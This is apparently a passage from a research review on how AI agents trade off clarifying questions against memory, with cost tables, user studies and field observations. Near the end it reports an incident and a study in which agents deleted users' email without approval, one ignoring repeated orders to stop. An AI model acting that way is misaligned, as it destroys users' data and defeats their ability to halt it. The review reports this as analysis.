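Gulati and colleagues estimated how much of an agent's work is wasted when a missing detail arrives late. They counted an action as wasted if the agent took it before the detail arrived and it did not appear in a run with full instructions. On TheAgentCompany's office tasks, the wasted share of earlier actions rose from 0% when the detail arrived 10% of the way through to 21.7% when it arrived 90% of the way through. On MCP-Atlas, the share rose from 38.4% to 52.9%. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of wasted actions rose from 0.7 to 10.4.

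These figures are upper limits, because an agent may learn something useful from an action it would not have needed with full instructions. They also measure only the agent's extra work. The person has to notice the mistake and explain it, which can take longer. Mehri and colleagues come closer to measuring the person's burden by counting corrections, and their 19-person study found that notes reduced the number of turns. Neither measure shows how long it takes to fix a mistake.

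### Reading the record

*Grounding Agent Memory in Contextual Intent* (2026) separately reports the computing used to write a memory as events happen and to read it when a request arrives. Its system uses more computing for writing than simpler methods do, but less for reading than other structured memories.

The best-known figures mainly cover reading. In *Mem0* (2025), Chhikara, Khant and colleagues tested their own company's memory system on ten long conversations, each followed by about 200 questions. All the methods below used GPT-4o-mini.

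| What the model read | Tokens per question | Median delay | Delay exceeded by 5% of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 26,031 | 9.9 s | 17.1 s | 72.9% |
| Two retrieved passages | about 512 | 0.8 s | 1.9 s | 61.0% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | 1,764 | 0.7 s | 1.4 s | 66.9% |

Compared with giving the model the full history, Mem0 reduced the amount of text the model read by 93% and the median delay by about nine seconds, but it produced fewer correct answers. Retrieving less text isn't always faster. LangMem, another system in the comparison, supplied only 127 tokens per question but took 18 seconds to find them.

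Newer measurements show that retrieval can keep prompts short even when the history is very long. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) describes a system that retrieves passages from the original sessions. On one benchmark, it gave Gemini 3 Flash about 6,500 tokens per question, 154 times fewer than the full history of about a million. The median delay was 1.3 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash and 5.2 seconds with GPT-4.1-mini for prompts of similar length, so the choice of model can matter as much as the size of the memory.

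After 20 sessions, the notes in MULTISESSIONCOLLAB averaged 216 tokens, compared with 21,748 for the full conversation history. Mehri and colleagues concluded that the full history was not a workable substitute for the notes. One experiment with the full history took about 17 hours on eight powerful AI chips (H100s), and using it lowered success on the medical problems.

Giving the agent only the last three sessions didn't raise its success rate either. On the logic problems, it succeeded 26.4% of the time with those sessions, 26.7% with no history and 30.3% with notes. But it needed 1.68 corrections with the three sessions and 1.89 with the notes, which contradicts the paper's statement that notes were better on every measure.

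The agent in these tests was Llama-3.3-70B, from 2024, so the drop in success may not apply to current models. The notes also took more computing than their length suggests, because a model had to update them after every session and select from them at every turn.

### Writing the memory

Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, included the writing. He gave several systems one conversation of 419 messages and asked 152 questions about it. These are the list prices of the model calls with Claude Opus 5.5:

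| Method | Writing the memory | Each question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full history | $0 | $0.117 | 95% |
| Retrieve messages by keyword | $0 | $0.013 | 90% |
| Mem0 | $25.88 | $0.074 | 95% |
| Let an agent search the record | $0 | $0.046 | 99% |

Answering all 152 questions from the full history cost $17.84, and writing Mem0's store cost more than that. Each question was then cheaper to answer from the store, so the store would pay for itself after 596 questions. The figure would be 545 with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, and 372 with GPT-4o-mini. Mem0 would never pay for itself compared with an agent that searches the record using Opus 5.5, because Mem0 also costs more per question.

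Peng ran each combination only once, on a single conversation short enough to fit into every model's input. The searching agent was more accurate mostly because it received photo captions that the other methods didn't. On questions that didn't involve photos, the agent's score differed from that of the full history by one answer. The agent's lower cost is the more important result, although a weaker model may not search well enough to benefit. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent cost more than the full history and answered only 63% of the questions correctly.

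*Beyond the Context Window* (2026) found a much earlier break-even point. With a history of 100,000 tokens, a memory built on Mem0 became cheaper than reading the history after about ten turns, allowing for the discount that providers give on recently processed text. The longer history can explain only part of the gap with Peng's results, because it also takes more computing to summarise. Peng's version processed every message separately and retrieved up to 200 facts per question, which probably made both writing to the memory and reading from it expensive.

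Comparing methods late in a conversation can also exaggerate the saving. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) estimates that at the 500th message, its memory is about five times as efficient as rereading the conversation. Over all 500 messages, however, it uses 4.7 million tokens instead of 6.9 million, about a third fewer.

Some memory systems use far more computing than they save. *FlexA-Mem* (2026) counted all the tokens used per task, including those for building the memory, on a test of questions about long chat histories. Reading the full history took 105,000 tokens, simple retrieval took 8,000, and the memory system A-Mem took more than a million. A memory that served many requests would spread the tokens used to build it across them, so how often an agent will use a memory matters as much as its design.

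### An illustrative break-even point

In this example with invented figures, an agent needs one detail in every session. Asking for it takes 15 seconds of the person's time. Using a remembered value takes none, but if the value is wrong, repairing the result takes 120 seconds.

If the memory is wrong in 5% of sessions, repairs take an average of 0.05 × 120 = 6 seconds per session, so the memory is cheaper than asking. If it is wrong in 15%, repairs take 18 seconds and asking is cheaper. The break-even error rate is

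time to ask / time to repair = 15 / 120 = 12.5%

The threshold depends on how serious the error is and on whether the interruption takes more time than the answer itself. The last column adds 45 seconds for the person to get back to what they were doing.

| Time to repair an error | Break-even error rate, 15-second question | Break-even error rate, 60-second interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | Asking never saves time |
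| 2 minutes | 12.5% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Claude Opus 5 got about 24% of the inferable details wrong in iPrefBench. If each repair took two minutes, relying on memory at that error rate would require an average of about 29 seconds of repair per detail. Asking would save time if the question took 15 seconds, but not if the interruption took a full minute. If the agent reported what it assumed and a repair then took only 30 seconds, the average would fall to about 7 seconds, and relying on memory would take less time than a 15-second question.

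The price of computing can also change which option is cheaper. If the person's time is worth $30 an hour, a 15-second question costs 12.5 cents, and a memory that is wrong 5% of the time costs an average of 5 cents in repairs. At Peng's prices, having Claude Opus 5.5 read the full history adds 11.7 cents, bringing the memory's total to 16.7 cents. That is more than the question costs, not counting the small amount of computing that asking uses. If an agent running on the same model searches the record instead, the total is 9.6 cents and the memory is cheaper. With GPT-6 Luna, reading the full history adds only a fifth of a cent, so nearly all of the memory's cost is the person's time.

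## Experiments with people, and how simulated users differ from them

The break-even figures in the previous section are based on the assumption that people notice and repair an agent's mistakes. *Is That Clear?* tested how often people do this, and whether answering clarifying questions first changes how often they do.

### How questions affect checking

In the experiment, 180 people each used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock, choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half answered two questions before the assistant made its recommendation, and the other half got the recommendation straight away. Every decision had three parts, each combining a stated requirement with a preference that the request left open. For example, one part of the lock decision required installation within a week but left open whether the buyer would install the lock personally.

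The researchers prepared the recommendations in advance to control the errors. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that each broke one stated requirement. One faulty recommendation was for a lock that the buyer could install personally, as requested, but that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find each error by comparing the roughly 200-word answer with a list of requirements shown beside it.

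| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Wrong answers whose error the person named | 38% | 30% |

People who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, as the previous section showed, and accepted more of them unchanged. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct answers and 13 points for wrong ones, so these people were readier to accept any answer but about as good as the others at telling right from wrong. Some of that readiness was justified, because the answers they reviewed matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group's answers followed preferences picked at random. Requests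 for changes based on taste fell from 19% to 11%.

The evidence that questions made people overlook more errors is weaker. The differences in naming errors and in how many errors people later said they had noticed (50% without questions and 40% with them) could each be due to chance.

A comparison within the group that answered questions is more informative. These people accepted 60% of wrong answers when the error was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was in the part it hadn't asked about. They identified 23% of the errors in the first case and 37% in the second. Both kinds of wrong answer followed the person's stated preferences in two parts and a random preference in the third, so overall fit can't explain the difference.

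The researchers offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that part of the decision is settled, or they may skim a paragraph that visibly matches what they asked for. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Either way, an assistant can identify the parts it has asked about, so the researchers suggest that it recheck them against the stated requirements.

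Questions can also prevent errors, and this benefit may outweigh the harm from people checking answers less. At these acceptance rates, people accept fewer wrong answers only if questions reduce the number of wrong answers by more than a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). The errors in this experiment broke requirements the person had already stated, and asking about preferences does little to prevent such errors. In LHAW, asking questions cut Claude Opus 4.5's failures on MCP-Atlas by more than half, but those failures came from details missing from the request.

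The participants also had nothing at stake in the decisions. Someone spending their own money on a lock might check the delivery date more carefully.

### Working with memory over several sessions

The 19 people in Mehri and colleagues' study were university volunteers with backgrounds in computer science and electrical engineering. Each worked through three sessions in a row with an agent that kept notes and three with one that didn't, first on coding alone and then on a mix of writing, mathematics and coding. The researchers gave them preferences to adopt, such as seeing a high-level plan before any details, and told them to make sure the agent complied.

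By the third session, the median conversation with memory took 6 turns for coding and 4 for mixed tasks, compared with 10 and 8 without memory. The table gives averages, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 5.

| | Turns, session 1 | Turns, session 3 | Satisfaction, session 1 | Satisfaction, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, with memory | 8.0 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Coding, without memory | 9.7 | 10.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
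| Mixed, with memory | 7.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Mixed, without memory | 8.7 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

Conversations with the note-taking agent were already shorter in the first session, when its memory was still empty, by 1.7 turns for coding and 1.0 for mixed tasks. Subtracting that initial difference leaves a reduction of about 2.1 turns for coding and 1.4 for mixed tasks by the third session. Even these figures are rough because so few people took part.

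Satisfaction changed more than length did, mainly because it fell sharply without memory. People probably got tired of repeating the same instructions. The assigned preferences may exaggerate this effect, since someone with a mild preference of their own would often not insist on it.

Participants also reported that remembered preferences worked less well than ones they restated during the session. Some found the agent less personal when the tasks varied, but by the third session the average rating for following preferences was higher on mixed tasks (4.5) than on coding tasks (3.9). The mixed tasks had fewer assigned preferences, which may have made the preferences easier to follow.

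The study didn't include planted errors or measure how carefully people checked answers, so it can't show whether memory also makes people less careful. Under the two explanations in *Is That Clear?*, a remembered preference should have the same effect as a question if people skim because an answer fits their wishes, but not if they skim because they have just discussed the matter. Repeating the experiment with an assistant that remembers preferences instead of asking about them would help to settle which explanation is right.

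### Questions that save time and questions that waste it

CollabLLM was trained using simulated conversations, and is one of the few models trained to ask questions that researchers have also tested with people. In the *CollabLLM* study, 201 online workers each wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of three assistants based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024. The assistants were the ordinary model, the same model with a prompt encouraging it to ask questions, and CollabLLM.

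Of the people who worked with CollabLLM, 56.9% rated their document as very good, compared with 39.3% of those who worked with the ordinary model. CollabLLM users also finished 10.4% faster than people with the ordinary model and 15.6% faster than people with the prompted one. By these figures, people took about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the ordinary one.

The simulated tests had suggested the opposite, because the prompted model wrote 12% less text per conversation than the ordinary one and so seemed more efficient. But text length doesn't measure the annoyance of answering a question twice, and one participant complained that the prompted assistant "asked me the same questions over and over". CollabLLM had the same fault to some extent, as another participant had to repeat information.

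The comparison supports training an agent to ask well over just telling it to ask. It is weaker evidence that the documents were better, because the only judges were the people who had just written them.

### How people reply when a plan is wrong

Most experiments on clarification rely on simulated users, so their results depend on how closely those users resemble people. Ask2Decide, the set of planning tasks introduced in *From Questions to Decisions*, allows a direct comparison between the two. For example, the agent might have to plan a morning's van rides without knowing that one van must be back by 10:00. An operator knows such facts but may answer only questions about a specific van, worker or other item. If the operator rejects the agent's plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

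Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the 43 tasks. The researchers compared them with an ordinary simulated user, a language model with the facts and the rules in its prompt. They then used the recorded sessions to build a calibrated version of the simulated user. Before each reply, a program sets the reply's length, how many facts it may reveal and how it reacts to a plan, based on how often people did each of these things. A language model then selects the facts and writes the reply.

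| | People | Ordinary simulated user | Calibrated simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that left out the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plan feasible | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Final plan optimal | 82% | 83% | 77% |

When a plan was wrong, people often said only that it was wrong, while the ordinary simulated user nearly always explained what to fix. The agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still ended up with plans of similar quality with both. It could infer from a bare rejection that something was missing, and it had two chances to find out what.

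The ordinary simulated user also made the start of the task harder than people did. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 48.5% of sessions with the simulated user, compared with 32.9% of sessions with people. A simulated user can therefore make one stage of a task too hard and another too easy, and the two errors can cancel out in the final score.

The participants had help that an ordinary user wouldn't have. Their screen could show whether a plan broke any of the conditions, and an optional assistant could point out which fact a question was about. Without that help, they might have accepted more bad plans.

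### Asking about the facts that matter

The researchers then used the calibrated simulated user to test four models on all 43 tasks. Some of the hidden facts change the best plan, while others, such as the return time of a second van that would be back early anyway, sound just as important but leave it unchanged.

Before submitting a first plan, GPT-6.1 Sol learned 52% of the facts that mattered and 41% of the lookalikes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash learned 43% and 38%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 39% and 32%. The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost no questions. On the 17 larger tasks with proven best plans, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned 37% of the facts that mattered and 39% of the lookalikes, so its questions did not favor the facts that mattered.

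GPT-6.1 Sol could usually solve the problems once it had the facts, but it had much more trouble choosing what to ask. Plans were scored from 0, the best possible plan, to 1, a plan that nobody could carry out. The model's first plans averaged 0.03 when it had all the facts and 0.60 when it had to ask for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 0.26 even with all the facts, so it also had trouble with planning.

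### What simulated customers get wrong

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, using tau-bench, the simulated customer service tasks on which researchers tested several of the methods for training agents to ask questions. In the 165 shop and airline tasks, 451 people played the customers, and then 31 language models played the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and it succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

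The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by supplying information early. A person might open with a first name and a vague request for help with a return, while a simulated customer gives a full name, email address, order number and date. People also sent more very short messages, which made up 29% of their turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. They expressed politeness in 15% of turns, compared with 49% for GPT-4o.

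More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people, and prompting wasn't an easy fix. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini how real customers behave, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. Ask2Decide's calibrated user did better. Averaged over 11 measures of how users reply, its gap from people was about half that of the ordinary simulated user. However, about half of the replies in that comparison came from the people whose habits were used to calibrate it, so it may resemble other people less closely.

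The choice of simulator also affects scores. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent on tau-bench's shop tasks. GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of these tasks. Among Americans, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. For those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%. Simulated results differed from the results with African American Vernacular English speakers by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 11.7 for Standard American English speakers. A test with one standard simulated customer would not have shown this difference between groups.

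Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulations make the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy. People succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where the agent had failed in all five simulated attempts. Part of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers used those same five attempts to choose the tasks, and an agent will occasionally fail five times in a row on a task it can sometimes solve.

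Their analysis of failures avoids that problem. They examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, and attributed 62% of the failures with people to the customer alone, compared with 40% of the failures with simulated customers. People misunderstood instructions or carried out only part of them. But the participants were acting out someone else's order from a written description, and would be less likely to forget what they wanted to return if they had bought it themselves.

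### Simulated judgement

Simulated users also judge agents differently than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' study, language models gave the agent higher ratings than the people who had dealt with it did, both for how human-like it was and for willingness to use it again.

Tau-bench decides whether a task succeeded by automatically checking whether the shop's or airline's records end up as expected, rather than by using such ratings. But people considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those that passed. Some of these people were probably mistaken, as many were in *Is That Clear?*. The automatic check can also reject an acceptable alternative, so neither verdict is fully reliable.

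Simulated users are especially poor at predicting whether people will check an answer. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) used an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up. The study covered five subjects and three levels of expressed confidence, which gave 15 reliance rates for a model to match.

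For confidently worded answers about college mathematics, people relied on the AI 90% of the time, while Phi-3.5-mini did so 95% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B only 5%. When the wording was unsure, people's rate fell to 15%, but Phi-3.5-mini's was still 83%. The closest model, Mistral Small, was off by an average of 22.5 points across the 15 rates. Using people's overall average for every case would have been off by 27.2 points, only slightly worse. All of these are open models from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but for now an experiment like *Is That Clear?* needs real participants.

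### Which earlier results hold up

The finding that agents start work without asking for what they need is fairly likely to hold for real users. An agent makes that mistake before the user has replied, so it depends little on how realistic the replies are. The mistake also occurred with people in Ask2Decide, where 32.9% of first plans were impossible to carry out when the agent had to ask people for the missing facts, compared with 6.3% when people gave it all the facts at the start.

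How much asking helps is less certain. The simulated users in LHAW and iPrefBench have an exact answer ready, whereas a person may give half of it or misunderstand the question. But iPrefBench's simulated owner answers only what the agent asks, while the customers in tau-bench give all their information at the start. The owner may even volunteer less than a real person, who might mention a fifth passenger without being asked. iPrefBench used human annotators to check the owner's verdicts on finished tasks, but that check doesn't show how realistic its replies were. The gains from asking measured in these tests could therefore be too high or too low.

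The case for guessing first and fixing mistakes later looks weaker. In the earlier restaurant example, guessing beat asking because a wrong guess, which was 30% likely, took only two minutes to correct. That assumed the person would always notice the mistake before reaching the restaurant, where it takes ten minutes to fix. If they overlook it a fraction *m* of the time, the average loss in minutes is

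0.3 × [2(1 − *m*) + 10*m*]

In *Is That Clear?*, people who hadn't answered any questions accepted 39% of wrong answers unchanged. With *m* = 0.39, guessing loses about 1.5 minutes and a question takes one, so the agent should ask. The break-even point is about one mistake in six. People would probably notice a wrong number of guests more often in a one-line confirmation than in a 200-word plan, so an agent that guesses should state its guess briefly and prominently.

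It is also harder for an agent to learn from corrections when users overlook its mistakes. The simulated users in Mehri and colleagues' main experiment objected to every lapse, which real people won't do. The 19-person study supports the claim that notes reduce repetition, but its participants were told to complain.

Small differences between methods are the least reliable results. The separately trained clarifier raised average success on tau-bench by 3.7 points, while changing the model that plays the customer can move a score by nearly nine points. Comparing two agents with the same simulated customer removes much of this variation, but one agent may still do better only because it suits that customer's habits. Training against a simulated user adds to this risk, since the agent can learn those habits. CollabLLM's results with people show that such training can carry over to real users.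 CIGAsk, CLEAT and the tau-bench clarifier also learned from simulated users and need similar tests with people.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

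## Observation of deployed assistants and coding agents

Some researchers have studied agents in ordinary use, where people bring their own tasks and preferences and have to deal with the results. These studies show how often agents ask questions, what assistants store about people, and how serious the consequences can be. They rarely show whether a question or a memory improved the result, because there is usually no record of the same request handled without it.

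### When a coding agent stops to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files and runs commands for its user. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic used its language model, Claude, to classify hundreds of thousands of sessions, which it divided into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when the agent finishes or asks something, or when the person interrupts.

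In one study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the rate of interruptions rose more slowly. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%, according to a summary of the study by the software company Cosmic.

Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 interruptions and for the agent's stops in 500,000 turns. These were the most common:

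| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
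| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about vague or incomplete requests, the problem that most experiments in earlier sections create on purpose. In nearly three times as many, the agent offered a choice of approaches. This can be useful even when the request is complete, because people may have no preference until they see the options, as with the shoppers in Saracay and colleagues' study.

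Some of the interruptions in the first row probably happened because the agent went ahead when it should have asked a question first. But that category also includes corrections of ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show how often this happened.

Anthropic warns that the agent's questions may be unnecessary or badly timed, and that product features may affect how often it asks. An agent that recognises its uncertainty should ask more on complex tasks, but complex tasks also contain more choices to ask about. Claude also judged complexity from the session itself, so asking many questions may have made a session look more complex.

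New users with about 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while experienced users did so in about 9%. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic thinks people move from approving actions in advance to watching and intervening, although experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

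The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so people usually get an early chance to spot a wrong assumption. In the longest turns, though, an agent can do a lot of work based on a wrong assumption. In late September 2025, one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 25 minutes, and by early January that threshold had risen to over 45 minutes.

### How products put questions to people

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, such as running a command. The agent doesn't ask what the person wants in these requests, and the person can catch a wrong guess only if they can recognise the mistake from that one action. In Plan Mode, the agent presents a plan before it changes anything, so the person can correct the whole approach at once.

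Approval matters most when an action can't be undone. Anthropic had Claude assess about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This suggests that agents can often guess first and fix mistakes later. But at that rate, a job of 125 actions would include one irreversible action on average, and the agent would have to recognise it before acting. People had some involvement in 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest ones.

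ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, can use what it remembers about a user and also ask clarifying questions. In an example from OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a June 2026 announcement about the assistant's memory, someone asks for help planning a few free days after a work trip to Singapore. ChatGPT remembers that they like wildlife photography, need strong air conditioning to sleep and prefer quiet dinners. It states these assumptions, looks up the weather and opening hours, and drafts a three-day plan. After that, it asks for the exact dates and whether the hotel is already fixed.

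As in iPrefBench, ChatGPT takes lasting tastes from the record and the details of this trip from the person. Asking its question at the end gives the person something useful straight away, but they have to read a long plan that their answer may change. OpenAI chose the example to promote the feature, so it doesn't show how often ChatGPT behaves this way.

### Whether the questions helped

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. An agent that stops to offer a choice of approaches is therefore often asking people to make a decision they usually leave to it.

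Claude rated each person's expertise at the task, partly by how precise their directions were. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kinds and value, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. Precise requests may have helped, but the rating also depended on what people asked Claude to check and on who corrected whom. A session that was going badly could have made someone look less expert.

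"Verified" here means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence of success, such as a passing test. But a program can pass its tests without doing what the person wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happened to the work afterwards or ask people whether they got what they wanted.

Agents ask more questions on hard tasks, which also fail more often, so a comparison of sessions with and without questions could make asking look harmful even if every question was useful. A company could test whether asking helps by randomly allowing or suppressing questions on similar requests, then checking the results with the users who made the requests.

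### What ChatGPT stored about its users

ChatGPT has had a preference memory since April 2024. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied ChatGPT histories donated by 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States. The users requested these histories from the company, as European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Each history logs every memory update, so the researchers could match each entry to the user's message just before it. They found 2,050 entries, belonging to 65 of the users.

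The user's message contained a phrase such as "remember" or "add to memory" in only 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% of entries without a detected request. A search for set phrases will miss some requests, but Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, also allowed for misspellings and requests in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, and found no request behind 95% of 7,051 entries from other users.

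An assistant that learns from ordinary conversation has to store some things without being asked, so people may not know what it has stored. Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves and found that it didn't always show a notification when it saved something.

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries overlap directly with what users had said, but the paper defines this measure as the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the comparison text. For this figure, that text included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written.

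| Text compared with the entry | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| The message that triggered it | 47% |
| All the user's messages so far in that conversation | 63% |
| The same, plus earlier memories from that conversation | 70% |
| The same, plus memories from past conversations | 84% |

Adding text also adds common words, so the overlap would rise somewhat even if the entries were inaccurate. GPT-4o gave a better indication of accuracy by judging whether each entry followed from the history. It rated 77% of the entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported.

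Some ratings were low because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. Others were low because ChatGPT was guessing about the user. For example, when someone asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT recorded that they liked Nirvana. That is probably true, but the person might have been choosing music for a friend.

The researchers classified about 38% of the entries as recording something the person liked, wanted or hoped for. The others aren't experience summaries in this sense. They include facts and passing activities, such as one user having learned what a Gantt chart is.

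GPT-4o labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data, as European law defines it. It labeled 7% as containing data in the law's specially protected categories, most often health, and 54% of participants had at least one such entry. These percentages are approximate because the researchers' labels agreed with GPT-4o's only 74% of the time. According to OpenAI's documentation at the time, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information unless the person asked.

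Zaman and Hoque studied health information in the histories of 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 766 of whom had memory entries. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, flagged 41% of the entries as health-related. It put most of these in a category for age, gender or occupation mentioned as background to a health question. The same model scored 82% of all entries as containing no personal health data, which would leave only 18% containing any. Symptoms made up about 2% of all entries, and stigmatised matters such as mental illness or drug use made up another 2%.

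In Zaman and Hoque's study of ChatGPT's memory, about 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries fell into the two highest risk levels. These figures don't support their claim that the memory disproportionately retains high-risk health information. Their concern that entries can outlast the need for them is more convincing. Someone who asks about a cough wants advice now, but an entry describing a persistent cough could affect answers long after they have recovered. The study gives examples of such entries but doesn't measure how common they are.

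The donated records show what ChatGPT stored, but not whether an entry improved a later answer. OpenAI's announcement compares answers with and without memory, but only for a few requests that OpenAI selected.

### Seeing, correcting and deleting memories

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older memory, a list of separate entries. In June 2026 OpenAI began introducing a replacement based on a background process it calls dreaming, which draws on many conversations and keeps rewriting what the assistant remembers. This is meant to keep memories from going out of date. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" should become a record that the person went. OpenAI reports that in the company's own tests, the new system recalls relevant facts better.

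According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, people can read a summary of what the assistant remembers and correct it by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. Below some answers, ChatGPT also lists sources it used, such as a past chat, a file or an email. Both the summary and the list may be incomplete, so a mistaken preference could influence an answer without appearing in either.

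Removing a fact from ChatGPT completely takes several steps. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT less likely to bring the fact up, but leaves the source in place. Deleting a chat may not delete a memory saved from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat, so a person has to delete both, along with any files that contain the fact, and disconnect any linked app where it appears. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. People can avoid creating memories by using a temporary chat.

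The older list of saved memories was easier to check. In Dash and colleagues' study, the 65 people with entries had an average of 32 each, few enough to read in a couple of minutes. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user said they had relied on the list as "a lightweight configuration layer" and found the change disruptive. Users can switch back to the list where that option is available.

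Outside researchers have lost access to memory entries too. Zaman and Hoque report that ChatGPT's data exports no longer seem to include them, and they found no comparable entries in exports from Claude or Google's Gemini. Either study would therefore be difficult to repeat on current systems.

### An agent that stopped waiting for approval

An agent also depends on summaries within a single long session, because a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. In a process developers call compaction, the agent's software typically has a model summarise everything so far as the session approaches that limit, then discards the original text and continues from the summary.

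In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, used OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to sort her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In her account, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

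The agent began deleting email. Yue told it to stop three times between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., but it continued, and she had to run to the computer it was working on. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted her entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause isn't certain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find, but might have missed one. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the new orders to stop. The incident shows how much can depend on one sentence in a summary, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often such sentences disappear.

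### How often compaction loses instructions

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) staged a similar task 100 times with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. They asked the agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told to. After compaction, they sent a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted the agent to go on but did not authorise any deletions.

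The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the original instruction, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary dropped it. Without that instruction, an agent could easily take "continue" as permission.

Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional emails and spam.

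In a broader test, the researchers inserted 15 different instructions into long records of chats, tool use and online research. The summaries kept only 17% of them on average. Instructions survived more often when they came late in the record or when the user repeated them or called them important. The chat records, however, artificially joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have assumed that an instruction in the first one no longer applied. But even with 126 instructions from real software issues, the best method kept only 28.6%.

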